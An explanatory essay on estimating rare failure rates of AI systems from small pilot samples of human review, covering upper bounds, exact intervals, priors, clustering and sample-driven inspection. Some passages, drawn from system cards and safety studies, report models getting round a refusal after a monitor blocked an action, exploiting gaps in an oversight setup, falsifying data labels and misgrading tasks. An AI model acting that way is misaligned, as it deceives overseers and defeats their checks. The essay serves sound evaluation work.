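# Estimating rare failures in AI outputs and training data from small pilot samples of human review

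## What a pilot sample is asked to estimate

A widely used AI system produces more text in a day than its developers could read in years, and the datasets used to train it can be even larger. This material includes failures such as a wrong drug dose, a security hole in generated code, or a home address that should never have entered a training set. People estimate how common such failures are by reading a sample. Because reading is slow, they often read a small pilot sample first and use it to decide where to read further. The pilot therefore has to give a first estimate of both how common failures are and where they occur, and a sample that is good for one purpose can be poor for the other.

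### Terms

A *population* is the complete set of things a reviewer wants to make a claim about, such as last month's chatbot replies or every document in a training set. An *item* is one member of it. The choice of item affects the rate. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages in the same traffic did.

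A *failure* is an item that a careful reviewer would judge to break a stated rule. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) define failure similarly for software in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, where a program fails on an input if its output is not one the specification allows. Rules for conversation are seldom that precise. Clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so the "careful reviewer" is partly an idealisation.

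Frankl and colleagues also explain that it is safer to count failures than the faults behind them, because two teams debugging the same program may repair it differently and so report different faults. The same problem arises with AI systems. Six hundred bad outputs might come from one mistake in training or from fifty, but reviewers can count the outputs without knowing how many mistakes caused them.

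The *failure rate* is the share of all items in the population that are failures. Write $y_i = 1$ if item $i$ is a failure and $y_i = 0$ if it is not. For a population of $N$ items the failure rate is then

$$\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i .$$

This is the number that a complete human review would produce, and a sample is a cheap attempt to get near it.

A *stratum* (plural strata) is a group of items, defined before review, from which the reviewer samples separately. The *review budget* is the total number of items that people can review. The *pilot sample* uses part of this budget, and its results guide the *main review*, which uses the rest. Counting the pilot toward the budget makes comparisons fairer. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) count every pilot label for this reason in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, which compares ways of choosing AI outputs for human annotation.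 They also point out that pilot results can affect both which items people read next and how much weight the pilot items get in the final estimate, and that carelessly pooling the two stages can bias that estimate.

### A million logged outputs

We will use the following invented example throughout. A company has a log of 1,000,000 outputs from its AI assistant, and 1,000 of them are failures. The company has sorted the log into four strata by type of use.

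| Stratum | Outputs | Failures | Failure rate | Share of all failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General chat | 700,000 | 70 | 0.01% | 7% |
| Coding | 200,000 | 100 | 0.05% | 10% |
| Medical questions | 90,000 | 180 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Long agent tasks | 10,000 | 650 | 6.5% | 65% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% |

The company can pay for 2,000 reviews. It uses 400 for a pilot and keeps 1,600 for the main review. The reviewer knows how many outputs each stratum holds but not the failure counts. The review is meant to estimate everything to the right of the "Outputs" column.

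Failures in this log are rare and concentrated in a few strata. Rarity, concentration and heavy-tailed harm can each occur without the others, though people often conflate them.

Whether a failure is rare depends on how often it occurs overall. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. Badly handled replies to these messages must be rarer still, because the two rates would be close only if most of the replies went wrong.

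Concentration is the degree to which failures cluster in particular kinds of output. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for disempowerment potential, meaning their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe kind, potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle, or about health, had much more disempowerment potential than technical ones. These ratings measure potential, and for the most part the researchers could not observe whether anyone came to harm. Rare failures can also be spread evenly across subjects. If an assistant garbled a date in one of every ten thousand replies regardless of subject, sorting the replies by subject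 would not help anyone find the garbled ones.

Harm per failure has a heavy tail when a few very harmful failures make up much of the total harm. Insurers know this pattern from data breaches and ransomware, where extreme events dominate total losses, according to evidence cited in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that losses from AI agents could follow the same pattern if developers and insurers do little to control severe risks, though this is a forecast. The table above has no column for harm, so a slightly rude reply and a deleted customer database each count as one failure. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge making the same simplification and add that their results can be applied separately to each level of severity.

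### Random sampling and its error

Random sampling selects items by chance, with probabilities the reviewer knows. In the simplest version, every item has the same probability of being selected. Selecting items this way allows the reviewer to draw conclusions about the items she has not read from the ones she has.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) separates what the reviewed items establish on their own from what the sampling method adds. Suppose someone has read 2,000 of the log's 1 million outputs and found 2 failures, but nobody recorded how she chose which outputs to read. Her labels alone prove only that the log contains between 2 and 998,002 failures, a rate between 0.0002% and 99.8%. If she chose the outputs at random, rates near the top of that range are extremely improbable.

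A stratified sample still gives a valid estimate if outputs are chosen at random within each stratum and each stratum is weighted by its size. Choi and colleagues group outputs by the model's stated confidence. They show that the estimate stays valid even when that confidence is badly wrong, because they use it only to form the groups. The estimate is not valid when a reviewer reads mostly suspicious outputs and then reports the raw share of failures among them.

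Two random samples from the same log will still give different answers. The *standard error* measures how much: it is the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples. For a simple random sample of $n$ items, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, give the textbook variance, whose square root is the standard error:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}.$$

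Here $\hat\theta$ is the failure rate in the sample, and the second fraction corrects for the share of the population that the reviewer has already read. With 400 items out of a million, that fraction is 0.9996, which is close enough to 1 to ignore. The size of the log therefore hardly matters, but the number of items read matters a great deal.

If the reviewer draws the pilot of 400 at random from the whole log, the standard error is about 0.16 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.1% failure rate the pilot is meant to estimate. Such a pilot contains 0.4 failures on average, and only about 4 of its items come from long agent tasks, where most of the failures are. Drawing all 2,000 reviews the same way reduces the standard error to 0.07 points, which is still more than half the failure rate. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, reducing the standard error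 to a tenth of the failure rate would take about 91,000 reviews.

A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. When a method for 95% intervals is applied to a great many samples, about 95% of the ranges it produces contain the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists as a common fallacy the belief that a particular range has a 95% chance of containing the true value, since that range either contains it or doesn't. The 95% rate also depends on all of the method's assumptions holding, including, in a review of AI outputs, that the reviewers label the items correctly.

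The range is usually calculated as the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, using the observed failure rate in place of the unknown true rate. This method breaks down when the sample contains no failures, which is likely in a pilot for rare failures. The observed rate and the calculated standard error are then both zero, so the range has zero width. In that case, reviewers need an upper bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with what they saw.

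### Estimating the rate and finding failures

Suppose the company only wanted to find as many failures as possible, and had guessed that it should look in long agent tasks. With 2,000 reviews, it would find about 130 failures there, compared with about 2 if it spread the reviews at random over the whole log. Reviewing the long tasks is far better for an engineer who wants cases to study and repair.

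Suppose a regulator asks how often the assistant fails. The 130 failures give a precise rate for agent tasks, 6.5%, which is 65 times the rate for the whole log. Weighting that rate by the stratum's size (agent tasks are 1% of the outputs) corrects most of the error, but it still misses the 350 failures outside agent tasks, which are in strata that nobody reviewed. The random sample does estimate the rate for the whole log, though very imprecisely.

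Software testers argued about this choice long before language models. Frankl and colleagues distinguish *debug testing*, which looks for defects, from *operational testing*, which uses the inputs expected in ordinary use. They asked which leaves a program more reliable once developers have fixed whatever the tests exposed, and found that either can do better. Debug testing is better when the tester guesses correctly where the bugs are. But a method can be very good at exposing failures that almost never occur in practice, and fixing those barely improves the program. Operational testing tends to find the frequent failures first and also yields a defensible estimate of reliability.

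Asgari and colleagues measured the conflict between finding failures and estimating accuracy. They tested 17 models that classify code, gave each method of choosing test cases a budget of 200 reviews, and repeated every run 30 times. In one task, deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, a simple random sample found about 41 failures, and its estimate of accuracy was typically off by 2.5 percentage points. A method called RHC-Sampling, which favours items that look risky and then corrects for this, found between 71 and 97 failures, depending on the signal of risk, but its estimate was typically off by 8.5 to 11.3 points. The correction is sound on average, but a failure among the items that looked safe gets a large weight when it is sampled, which probably causes much of the extra error.

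The conflict does not always occur, though. In the same task, one method beat random sampling on both counts, finding about 47 failures with an error of 1.9 points. It repeatedly assigns the next review to the stratum where it should reduce uncertainty most, and the researchers paired it with one particular signal. This was a favourable pairing among the 84 they tried, and a reviewer would have had to pick it in advance. Failures were also common in this task, with the models getting between 1% and 34% of the cases wrong. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 200 would usually contain no failures, so these results show the direction of the trade-off better than its size.

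OpenAI uses separate measurements for the two aims. It estimates rates from live traffic, and it tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong. On more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated grading scored the updated GPT‑5 as 91% compliant with the behaviour the company wants. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests are "not representative of average production traffic", so the 91% score doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandles 9% of conversations about self-harm and suicide in ordinary use.

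### Outputs can be generated again

The log in the example is fixed, so anyone who read all million outputs would know its failure rate exactly, apart from errors of judgement. But the company may care more about the model that produced the log. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a prompt that got a good reply once may get a bad one the next time.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, first 5 times each and then, in a separate run, 150 times each. The share of unsafe responses was almost the same in both runs, at 7.50% and 7.54%, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Five tries per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate, but far too few to identify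 which prompts could produce unsafe responses.

If a prompt leads to a failure with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a prompt that fails 1% of the time, that chance is about 5% after 5 tries and 78% after 150.

However, the figure of 1,554 may be too high. An automatic judge labelled the responses, and when one of the researchers scored 200 of them by hand, roughly a fifth of those the judge had flagged were not failures. Each prompt had 150 responses, and a single false flag among them is enough to put a harmless prompt on the list.

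A training set contains a fixed number of failures. If three of its documents contain a planted error, drawing the same documents again does not produce a fourth. To see more of the failures, a reviewer has to read more of the set or find a better way of choosing which part to read.

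## What a small sample can show about a rare failure

A pilot of 400 outputs drawn at random from the company's whole log will probably contain no failures, even though the log holds 1,000 of them. A sample with no failures still rules out high failure rates, and the more outputs are reviewed, the lower the rates it can rule out.

### A sample with no failures

Suppose a share $p$ of the items are failures and a reviewer draws $n$ items at random. Each item is sound with probability $1-p$, so the chance that all of them are sound is

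$$\Pr(\text{no failures}) = (1-p)^n .$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $n = 400$ this comes to 0.67, so about two pilots in three would find nothing. Even if the company used all 2,000 reviews in its budget this way, it would find nothing 14% of the time.

To get an upper bound, the reviewer runs the formula backwards and asks which failure rate would make a clean sample just 5% likely:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

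By the rule of three, if a reviewer finds no failures in a sample of $n$, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. After a clean pilot of 400, the bound is about 0.75%, so a log of one million entries could hold as many as 7,500 failures. If the log actually holds 1,000, the bound is correct but loose. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The 95% bound also rises if the reviewer finds failures, to about $4.7/n$ with one and $6.3/n$ with two. All of these bounds assume that the reviewer recognises every failure she reads.

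The company can also use the rule to plan its sample size. To show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 reviews without a failure. But a system that only just meets the standard will almost never pass this test. A system with a true rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would pass only 22% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.01% would pass 74% of the time.

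### Exact and normal intervals

The same reasoning gives a two-sided interval for any number of failures. If the reviewer finds $x$ failures in $n$ items, the exact or Clopper-Pearson interval runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

$$\Pr(X \ge x \mid p_L) = 0.025 \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(X \le x \mid p_U) = 0.025 ,$$

and $X$ is the number of failures in a random sample of $n$, which follows a binomial distribution. The lower limit is the rate at which finding so many failures would be improbable, and the upper limit is the rate at which finding so few would be. When $x = 0$ the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is about $3.7/n$. This is higher than $3/n$ because a two-sided interval keeps half of its 5% error for the other end. For a clean pilot of 400, the two conventions give 0.92% and 0.75%, so anyone who publishes such a figure should state which one they used.

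The more familiar normal interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, has zero width when the sample contains no failures. With one failure in 400, it includes impossible negative rates, running from −0.24% to 0.74%, while the exact interval runs from 0.006% to 1.4%. For the example log, 67% of pilots give a zero-width interval that misses the true rate, so the nominal 95% normal interval contains the true rate only about a third of the time.

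In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how well the normal interval performs in small language-model evaluations. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies this interval for large samples. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of between 3 and 100 questions, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The shortfall is small because most of the simulated accuracies were far from 0 and 100%, where the interval performs far worse.

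Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval to Clopper-Pearson, which tends to be wider than necessary. There is still some reason to use Clopper-Pearson, the exact method, for an upper bound after a clean sample. The one-sided Wilson bound for a clean pilot of 400 is 0.67%, but a log with that failure rate would produce a clean pilot nearly 7% of the time instead of 5%. The difference is small, but it means the Wilson bound understates how high the failure rate could be.

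### How many reviews a precise estimate takes

An upper bound may be enough for a decision about release. Someone who wants to know whether failures have become rarer since last month needs an estimate with a small error relative to the rate itself. Dividing the standard error by $p$ gives the relative standard error:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}} .$$

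Here $np$ is the average number of failures in the sample. Precision therefore depends on how many failures the reviewer finds, and a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, however rare they are.

| Failure rate | Random reviews for a relative standard error of 10% | Reviews without a failure that put the upper bound at this rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9,900 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | about 3,000 |
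| 0.001% | about 10,000,000 | about 300,000 |

The 91,000 reviews calculated earlier for the example log are fewer than 99,900 because that log is finite. At one minute per item, ten million reviews would take one person about 80 working years. A relative standard error of 10% is often more precise than necessary. Ten failures give a relative standard error of 32%, which is enough to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from a rate of 1%.

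Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, arrive at the same figure of ten million for a model that is right 99.999% of the time. Such a model fails about 10 times in a million queries, while a model that is right 99.9% of the time fails about 1,000 times. On one template for grade-school maths problems, with each answer decided by a majority vote over 16 attempts, they estimated failure rates of 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b-low and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Random samples of 2,000 from each model would contain 0.5 and 1.2 failures on average, too few to rank them. Kim and colleagues could tell the models apart because they used importance sampling, which draws failure-prone problems more often and then reweights the results to correct for this.

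Two samples with no failures can't show which model fails less often. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) asked a small open model to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. They then fine-tuned the model on secure examples to make insecure answers rarer. Two thousand runs of each version typically produced no insecure answers. That puts the same upper bound, 0.15%, on both versions' rates of insecure answers, so it doesn't show whether the fine-tuning had any effect. It took a few hundred thousand runs to confirm that it did.

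### Published results

Some published evaluations are large enough to measure a rare behaviour directly. Reichherzer and colleagues report that, for the 2024 o1 system card, OpenAI ran an automatic deception monitor over responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts and it flagged 0.17%, or about 170. The exact interval is 0.15% to 0.20%. This interval accounts only for sampling error, so it doesn't show how many of the flagged responses were really deceptive or whether synthetic prompts resemble real ones.

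When an evaluation finds no failures, the number of runs is the most important figure in the report. Reichherzer and colleagues also cite a 2025 anti-scheming study by Schoen and colleagues, on training models not to pursue hidden aims. The study found no misgrading by the model o4-mini AS in 2,800 rollouts (complete runs of a model on a task). The upper bound on the misgrading rate is 0.11%, so the model could still misgrade in about one run in 930.

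OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several failure rates of zero. One test checks whether the model tries to get round a refusal after a second model, called Auto-review, has blocked an action. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 5% of rollouts at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI's description of the test doesn't give the number of rollouts, but the results imply a rough minimum. GPT-5.6 Sol went further and exploited gaps in the Auto-review setup in 0.3% of cases, and a share that rounds to 0.3% requires at least 286 rollouts. If Astra had at least as many, the upper bound on its rate is about 1% or lower, which is a very clear improvement over 5%. The test can't show whether Astra would do this once in a hundred attempts or once in a million.

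OpenAI reports a misalignment rate of "0.00% across 151 tasks" for *dots*, its always-on agents built on Astra, in a test with misleading hints. The upper bound on the true rate is 2%, so the result is not precise to a hundredth of a percent, as the two decimal places imply.

The same card reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave models a simulated research task in which they could falsify data labels. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, as it did the older model, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification and reporting another zero. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 further runs, whose prompts explained the harm that false labels would do.

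OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra in place of the original model. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, an automatic monitor flagged 34 runs at level 3 and none at level 4, which covers actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan.

Multiplying an upper bound by the volume of use shows how many failures a clean test leaves possible.

| Test with no failures | Runs | Upper bound | Failures still possible per million similar runs |
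|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *dots*, misleading hints | 151 | 2.0% | 20,000 |
| o4-mini AS, misgrading | 2,800 | 0.11% | 1,100 |
| Astra, false labels after an explanation of the harm | 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| Astra, severity-4 flags in coding | 54,218 | 0.0055% | 55 |

Each result is also compatible with no failures at all, so the last column is not a forecast. It also applies only to similar tasks. OpenAI's coding tasks came from its own employees, and the company warns that outside use differs. Six days after publishing the card, it added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A larger sample lowers the bound only for the kind of task tested.

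### How a prior decides the answer

A Bayesian analysis includes what the reviewer knew beforehand, which an upper bound leaves out. It expresses that knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before anyone reads an item. Updating the prior with the review results gives the *posterior*. A common prior is the Beta distribution, written $\text{Beta}(a,b)$, which acts roughly like an earlier sample with $a$ failures and $b$ sound items. After $n$ reviews without a failure, the posterior is $\text{Beta}(a, b+n)$, with mean $a/(a+b+n)$.

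The table shows what four reviewers would conclude from the same clean pilot of 400. After the pilot, each reviewer is 95% sure that the true failure rate is below the limit in the last column.

| Belief before the pilot | Expected rate afterwards | 95% limit afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|
| All rates equally likely, Beta(1, 1) | 0.25% | 0.74% |
| Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), a standard choice that leans toward the extremes | 0.12% | 0.48% |
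| Probably like last year's model, which failed about once in 1,000, Beta(1, 999) | 0.07% | 0.21% |
| Even odds that this failure is impossible, otherwise all rates equally likely | 0.0006% | 0% |

The reviewer who expected something like last year's model started with a 95% limit of 0.30%, and the pilot only reduced it to 0.21%, so most of her conclusion came from the old model. The last reviewer ends up 99.75% sure that the failure cannot happen, and her arithmetic is correct. A clean pilot is more likely if the rate is exactly zero than if it is anything else, so a clean pilot will always raise the probability of a zero rate for a reviewer who began by thinking it possible but not certain.

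Bowyer and colleagues give all rates equal prior weight so that the benchmark results alone determine the error bars, and they caution that a more informative prior can be arbitrary. With no failures in the sample, though, any prior affects the estimate. The priors in the first two rows are both meant to be neutral, but their expected rates differ by a factor of two. The choice matters little once the reviewer has found enough failures. With 170 flags in 100,000 responses, the Beta(1, 1) and Beta(1, 999) priors give expected rates of 0.171% and 0.169%.

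### Similar items count for less

The formula $(1-p)^n$ also needs items that fail independently. Twenty replies from one conversation, or ten variants of one test question, tend to succeed or fail together, and then the later ones add little. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*. For groups of $m$ items whose outcomes have a correlation $\rho$ within each group,

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

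The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent items that would give the same precision as the grouped sample. It equals the number of items when $\rho = 0$ and the number of groups when $\rho = 1$.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this formula on real evaluations, including GSM-Symbolic, a maths benchmark that generates many variants of each question template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were 10 variants from each of 10 templates. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so by the formula the second set gave about as much information as 13 independent problems. For coding tasks from the same repository, the correlation was about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only about as much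 information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

In its tests of *dots*, OpenAI sent the agents 16,600 malicious emails and saw no successful attack. If the emails were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.018% per email. But the emails arrived in 100 rollouts, with 166 attacks in each. A correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within a rollout would reduce the effective sample to about 950 and raise the bound to roughly 0.3%. If all the attacks in each rollout succeeded or failed together, the bound would be 3%. Readers can calculate these bounds because OpenAI publishes the number of rollouts as well as the number of emails.

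A sample with no failures can't be used to estimate the correlation, because every outcome in it is the same. Qiu addresses a related problem by estimating $\rho$ from a pilot or from earlier systems' results. On the maths benchmark, this predicted the spread of scores to within a few percent once he also allowed for the limited supply of templates. The method may not carry over to rare failures, since his benchmarks measured ordinary success and failure. Adjusting the standard error afterwards is less reliable in small samples. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual correction for grouped questions still gave intervals that too often missed the true value, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups did well at every sample size.

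### Whether testing can show extremely low failure rates

Engineers of safety-critical software did the same arithmetic in the early 1990s. For a flight-critical aircraft component, the permitted probability of failure was $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion missions without a failure, or about 3.4 million years of operation. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level.

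Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. The first is a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the failures found and fixed so far and extrapolates it, but they found that this still needs too much testing. The second is a fault-tolerant design, which runs several separately written programs side by side. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs, and they fail independently, both fail together once in ten billion runs. But their failures may not be independent, because two teams can misread the same specification in the same way, and confirming such a low rate of joint failure would take billions of runs.

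Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that testing cannot validate ultra-high reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites their argument alongside a similar admission in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. In a Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start, the chance that $n$ runs without a failure will be followed by another $n$ is $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, or about one half. After a million clean runs, a tester can therefore be only about 50% sure that the next million will be clean. To be 99.9% sure of that next million, the tester would need about a billion clean runs first.

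One reply is that few rules for AI outputs require a failure rate close to $10^{-9}$. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest", and such levels are often all a company needs. A chatbot that garbles one date in 10,000 may be acceptable, and 30,000 clean reviews could support a claim that the error rate is no higher than that. The reply is weaker for an agent that can delete a customer's database, because at a few million tasks a day, even a one-in-a-million failure rate would mean several deletions daily.

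A language model can complete far more runs in a day than an aircraft can fly missions, but labelling that many outputs is difficult. People cannot read billions of them, and an automatic judge that wrongly flagged one sound output in a million would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each real failure at a failure rate of $10^{-9}$. Clean runs are also evidence only about the system that produced them, and developers replace their models every few months.

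Another reply is that testing is never the only evidence. An engineer who has proved that a program cannot write to a certain file has good reason to put a large prior weight on a failure rate of zero, and a modest number of clean runs can then support a strong claim. I think this is the best answer to Butler and Finelli, but anyone who gives it concedes their main point, since the confidence comes from the proof.

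Testers can also sample non-randomly. Reichherzer and colleagues estimate failure rates down to about $10^{-5}$ with around 1,000 labelled runs, by making the failure more common and then calculating the original model's rate. This takes far fewer runs than direct sampling, but a rate of $10^{-9}$ is still about 10,000 times lower than the lowest of these.

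## Using a pilot to find where failures concentrate

A pilot that is too small to measure a failure rate may show which strata of a log need more review. A reviewer who reads 20 of the company's long agent tasks has a 74% chance of finding a failure, while 20 general chat replies will almost certainly contain none. How much a pilot helps depends on how much failure rates differ between strata and whether a few hundred reviews are enough to identify the strata with high rates.

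### Measuring concentration

One measure of concentration is the share of all failures that fall in the strata with the highest failure rates. The table adds the example log's strata one at a time, in descending order of failure rate.

| Strata included | Share of outputs | Share of failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Long agent tasks | 1% | 65% |
| and medical questions | 10% | 83% |
| and coding | 30% | 93% |
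| and general chat | 100% | 100% |

If every stratum had the same failure rate, the two percentages in each row would be equal.

The *total variation distance* describes the whole pattern with one number. If stratum $h$ holds a share $W_h$ of the outputs and a share $F_h$ of the failures, the distance is

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_h |F_h - W_h| .$$

The measure is zero when all strata have the same failure rate and approaches 1 when a tiny stratum holds all the failures. For the example log it is 0.73, so 73% of the failures would have to move to another stratum to make the rates equal.

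Both measures depend on how the company sorts its log, because a pilot can only compare the strata that somebody thought of. If the company had sorted the same million outputs by day of the week, it would probably have seen no concentration, even though the agent tasks would be failing just as often.

### Sample-driven inspection

Software teams met this problem when they had more documents than time to read them. In a software inspection, people read specifications, designs or code to find faults, which are the mistakes that may later make a program fail. Thelin, Petersson and Wohlin, in *Sample-Driven Inspections*, proposed reading a little of every document before deciding which ones to read in full. The method has four steps:

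1. Read a share $a_i$ of each document $i$ and count the faults found, $d_i$.
2. Estimate the faults in the whole document as $d_i/a_i$.
3. Rank the documents by this estimate.
4. Spend the remaining time on the documents at the top.

In their worked example, a project manager has five design documents of about ten pages each, and a reviewer reads two pages of each. The manager doesn't know the figures in the first column.

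| Faults in the document | Found in the 20% pilot | Estimated total | Read in full? | Faults exposed |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 20 | 3 | 15 | Yes | 20 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| 15 | 1 | 5 | No | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | No | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | No | 1 |

A fault counts as exposed if it is on a page that somebody read, whether or not the reader noticed it. The pilot and the main inspection together expose 35 of the 55 faults, or 64%. Readers cover one fifth of all five documents and the other four fifths of two, which equals 2.6 documents, or 52% of a complete inspection. Reading the same amount at random would expose about 52% of the faults.

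The pilot ranking was wrong because the document with 15 faults looked no worse than one with 5, so reviewers did not finish reading it. They found 35 faults, compared with the 39 they would have found with a correct ranking, but this was still more than random reading would have found.

### Simulations and industrial data

Thelin and colleagues then simulated ten documents containing 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 faults, for a total of 550. The simulated team had enough time to read five and a half documents, so choosing documents at random would find 55% of the faults on average. The researchers varied the size of the pilot from 10% to 50% of each document, the number of reviewers from one to five, and the reviewers' ability. They ran each of the 45 combinations 1,000 times.

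With a 20% pilot and reviewers of mixed ability, the method exposed a median of 68% of the faults. A perfect ranking after the same pilot would have exposed at most 73%, so the pilot achieved most of the possible gain. A larger pilot ranks the documents more reliably but leaves less time to act on the ranking. After a 50% pilot, the team can finish only one document, and even a perfect ranking exposes just 59%. Thelin and colleagues recommend that one reviewer read 20–30% of each document.

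These results assume that the pages in the pilot are typical of the document. The researchers cite a book on inspections by Gilb and Graham, who argued that the same types of fault recur throughout a document, so one or a few pages give a fair picture. To test what happens when the pages aren't typical, Thelin and colleagues clustered the faults in certain parts of the documents and stopped choosing the pilot pages at random. The median fell to 63%, still better than 55%. But they invented the clustering patterns, so the result doesn't show how much the method's performance would drop on real documents.

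The number and skill of the reviewers had little effect on the ranking. A reviewer who misses two thirds of the faults in every document will still tend to find the most in the worst one. But skill strongly affects how many faults the team finds. Across the 30 data sets on which the researchers based their simulation, a reviewer had on average only a 27% chance of detecting a given fault.

Runeson and Thelin (2003), in *A case study using sampling to improve software inspection effectiveness*, applied the method to industrial data from inspections of requirements specifications. They tried several sampling strategies and divided the documents into segments of different sizes. In most cases the method did better than choosing at random what to read, even though the faults were fairly evenly distributed. Thelin, Ahrefors and colleagues (2004), in *Applying sampling to improve software inspections*,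 used an industrial case study to validate the simulation model and also judged the method suitable for use. Random choice is a low standard, though, because most managers have some idea of which documents are likely to be bad.

### The same method with rare failures

In the simulation, a 20% pilot included 2 to 20 faults per document. The company's 400-output pilot would include about 7 failures across the whole log, and only if reviewers read 100 outputs from each stratum.

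If the company instead followed the original method and read the same percentage of every stratum, it would cover far fewer. The simulated documents were all the same size, but general chat is 70 times as large as long agent tasks. A pilot that reads 0.04% of every stratum includes only 4 agent tasks, and there is a 76% chance that none of them is a failure. With 100 reviews of each stratum, by contrast, agent tasks have the highest observed failure rate in 99.6% of pilots.

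Reviewing the same number of items from each stratum causes a problem in the second step, which scales up the counts. One failure among 100 chat replies becomes an estimate of 7,000 failures in general chat, while 6 failures among 100 agent tasks become only 600. If strata are ranked by estimated total, agent tasks do not rank first in about one pilot in five, usually because of a single failure among the medical questions. A reviewer who wants to find the most failures per hour should therefore rank strata by observed rate. The two rankings are the same for documents of equal size.

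Agent tasks are easy to identify because their failure rate is high. It is much harder to rank medical questions, where 0.2% of outputs are failures, above coding, where 0.05% are. The probability that a pilot ranks them correctly can be calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Reviews of each stratum | Medical looks worse (correct) | Tie | Coding looks worse |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 17% | 79% | 4% |
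| 1,000 | 73% | 19% | 8% |
| 3,400 | 95% | 3% | 2% |

With 100 reviews of each, nearly all the ties are pilots that found no failures in either stratum. Reviewing 1,000 of each would use the company's entire budget and still produce the wrong order 8% of the time. That is more often than with 100, because some pilots that would have tied now rank the strata in the wrong order. To get the order right 95% of the time, the company would need about 6,800 reviews for these two strata alone.

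Mistakes in this part of the ranking matter little if the aim is to find failures. The 1,600 reviews left after the pilot would find about 3 failures in medical questions or 1 in coding, but about 104 in agent tasks. Thelin and colleagues saw the same pattern in their simulations, where the method ranked documents well if they differed greatly. It ranked similar documents badly, but their order mattered less.

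The low counts also make reviewer skill more important. A reviewer who recognised only 27% of the failures she read, as in the average software inspection, would find no failures in 17% of pilots of 100 agent tasks. A careful reviewer would find none in about one pilot in 800.

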